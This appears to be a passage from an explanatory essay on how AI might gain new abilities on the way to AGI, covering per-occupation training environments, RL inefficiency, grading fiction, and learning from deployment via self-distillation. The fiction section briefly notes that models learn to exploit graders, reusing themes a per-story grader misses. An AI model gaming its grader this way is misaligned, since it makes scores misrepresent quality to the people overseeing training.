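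New methods also pose a problem that Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models can work with transformers because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. A technique that an AI system has just invented has no such literature, so a model that needs many examples to learn will handle it poorly. Automated researchers could therefore match people at using existing techniques but fall behind them at using newly discovered ones. They could write the missing tutorials themselves, though this would take some effort. Forethought expects such problems to slow an intelligence explosion, but would be surprised if they more than doubled its length.

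### Training environments for one job after another

AI researchers could also train models on each occupation separately instead of searching for a better learner. Each training environment consists of a simulated workplace, a task and a way to score the result. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of a cross-border leveraged buyout, in which an investor buys a company in another country largely with borrowed money. A data company hires an expert in such deals, who assembles realistic company documents and spreadsheets and writes the criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of environments like this and have their models attempt the tasks repeatedly.

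The essay values this data industry at $10 billion, possibly rising to $100 billion within a few years. Much of that money pays for people. Patel says that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write example answers and scoring rules, and that some companies advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files.

Training a skill requires a program that can check the result, but that alone doesn't make the training easy. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asks why AI has improved more slowly at using websites than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item. He thinks the main neglected reason is that models need to repeat a task many times under identical conditions. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but Amazon would block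 a thousand agents that kept practising at its checkout.

Developers work around this by building copies of services such as Slack and Gmail, which currently takes a lot of labour. Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once coding agents can build accurate copies, and notes that rebuilding a complex application is also good practice at coding. According to invertedpassion, agents are already improving every part of the training process and could help interview the human experts too.

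The two paths overlap when coding agents help build the environments in which a model learns other work. A model might learn bookkeeping task by task in a simulated office, but any time that coding agents save in building that office counts in favour of the coding thesis. How much time they save depends on how much of the work is engineering and how much requires expert knowledge of bookkeeping. A coding agent can reproduce an accounting program in an afternoon, but it still has to find out which irregular invoices a good bookkeeper would question.

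Some jobs can hardly be turned into an environment. Nobody can rerun an election repeatedly to find out which speech won it, and a new business may take years to succeed or fail. Baseten (2026) adds that nobody can list all of an employee's tasks in advance, whereas a developer can specify what a document summary should contain.

Training on long tasks is also inefficient. When a model succeeds half the time, learning whether an attempt passed or failed gives it at most one bit of information. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a task that requires more than a million tokens therefore yields less than one bit per million tokens. Partial credit helps, but someone has to decide which partial results deserve it.

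In his 2025 essay, Patel took this effort as evidence that AGI was not close. If models will soon learn on the job, he argued, companies are wasting money by training them to use spreadsheets now, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. He quoted Millidge, who compared the work to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote specialists' reasoning as rules. On this view, if developers need so much expert data, their models still lack the core learning ability that an AGI must have.

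The argument shows that the models of 2025 learned poorly, which few people would deny. It is weaker evidence about how soon better learners will arrive, because a company that expected them in two years would still want a product to sell until then. Developers might also train common software skills into a model that learns well, since one round of training can serve millions of users. Patel accepts this for browsers and command lines but thinks most jobs depend too much on a particular company's habits for it to work.

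### Teaching a skill the researcher lacks

The coding route requires an AI researcher to build models with abilities it lacks, such as interpreting a photograph or writing a good novel, which may seem impossible. If it had to master every skill before teaching it to a model, the route would be circular, because AI would need general ability before its research could produce it.

Human researchers have never had to meet that standard. The people who built AlphaZero didn't have to play Go better than their program, because the rules of the game determined who won. Similarly, photographs with correct labels can be used to measure how well a vision system works. An automated researcher that is poor at vision could try a new design, read the error rate and keep the version that makes fewer mistakes. It would mainly need to be good at designing experiments.

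Fiction has no such labels. A researcher can collect novels that readers admire, train a grader on people's preferences and hire editors to check the results. But models learn to exploit graders, and a researcher who can't judge prose well might not notice. According to 张, Schulman observed that models after reinforcement learning keep reusing the same themes and character names. A grader that read one story at a time could score every story highly and miss the repetition.

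Schulman also said that the teams refining models need many people to judge how a model should behave in countless situations. An AI company could hire those people, so the objection is much weaker outside the sealed data centre. It still applies somewhat to skills that only another skilled person can judge, because the human graders, rather than the AI researchers, would then set the pace of progress.

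Forethought identifies a harder case, in which models have to surpass the best people and no expert can provide a better example. AI systems would then have to create their own superior data, perhaps by thinking for longer or by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. This matters much more for superintelligence than for AGI. AGI only has to match skilled people, so human experts can supply examples and judgements until the system reaches that level.

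### Collecting data from use

The remaining way to supply the missing abilities is to let models learn from the work they do for customers. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel estimates that AI companies spend 30–50% of their computing power on running models for users, and that the models learn almost nothing from this work. He compares the models to a brilliant graduate student who is never allowed to take an internship.

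Some models do learn from use. The coding tool Cursor has a model that predicts programmers' next edits and learns from which predictions they accept. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. O'Neill described a five-hour cycle for another Cursor model, in which the company tests a new version and releases it if it has improved. These models get the same kind of feedback from an enormous number of users, while a model working in a hospital's purchasing office would have only one purchasing manager to learn from.

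A model could keep everything it sees at the hospital in its context, but this would take a lot of memory. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about two million words in six months of full-time work. Llama 3 70B uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory per token. At one token per word, six months would fill 640 gigabytes, more than four times the size of the model, not counting everything on the screen. Newer designs compress this memory, but forgetting most of the details is also part of how people learn.

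A method called on-policy self-distillation tries to move the useful part into the model's parameters. One copy of the model, the teacher, has the record of a week's work, $c$, in its context, and another copy, the student, doesn't. The student attempts a task $x$, and training reduces the difference between the two copies' predictions at each token:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_t D\Big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; p(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

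Here $y_{<t}$ is what the student has written so far, and $D$ measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. If the record shows that a supplier always delivers late, the teacher allows for the delay when it plans an order, and the student gradually learns to do so without the record. The method doesn't need a program to check whether the plan was good, but it does assume that the teacher's conclusions from the week were correct.

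O'Neill reported that after hundreds of small updates of this kind, models begin to lose general abilities. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters less, so it causes less forgetting but also adds little new knowledge. Sutton considers the forgetting "totally curable", and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that a solution may be closer than people assume. Learning and forgetting are both measurable, so this seems like a good problem for automated researchers.

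Experience of real jobs would still have to come from outside the AI companies. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience in that job. Many companies would refuse because rivals might benefit from their knowledge, and AI companies now win customers by promising never to train on customer data. Forethought expects agreements that let only one company use the trained model, and guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of an intelligence explosion. Automation could take much longer in a public hospital, which faces less competition and whose staff have little reason to help train their replacement.

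Part of this delay affects adoption rather than the date of AGI, but developers would probably need to test a system in some real workplaces to find out whether it could learn purchasing as fast as a person. Suppose six years of work remain when an automated coder arrives, four to find a good learning method and two to try it in real jobs and fix what goes wrong. If AI makes the research four times as fast but doesn't speed up the trials, the six years become three, which just meets the coding thesis's threshold. If the trials take three of the six years, the same speedup leaves three years and nine months, and the thesis fails.
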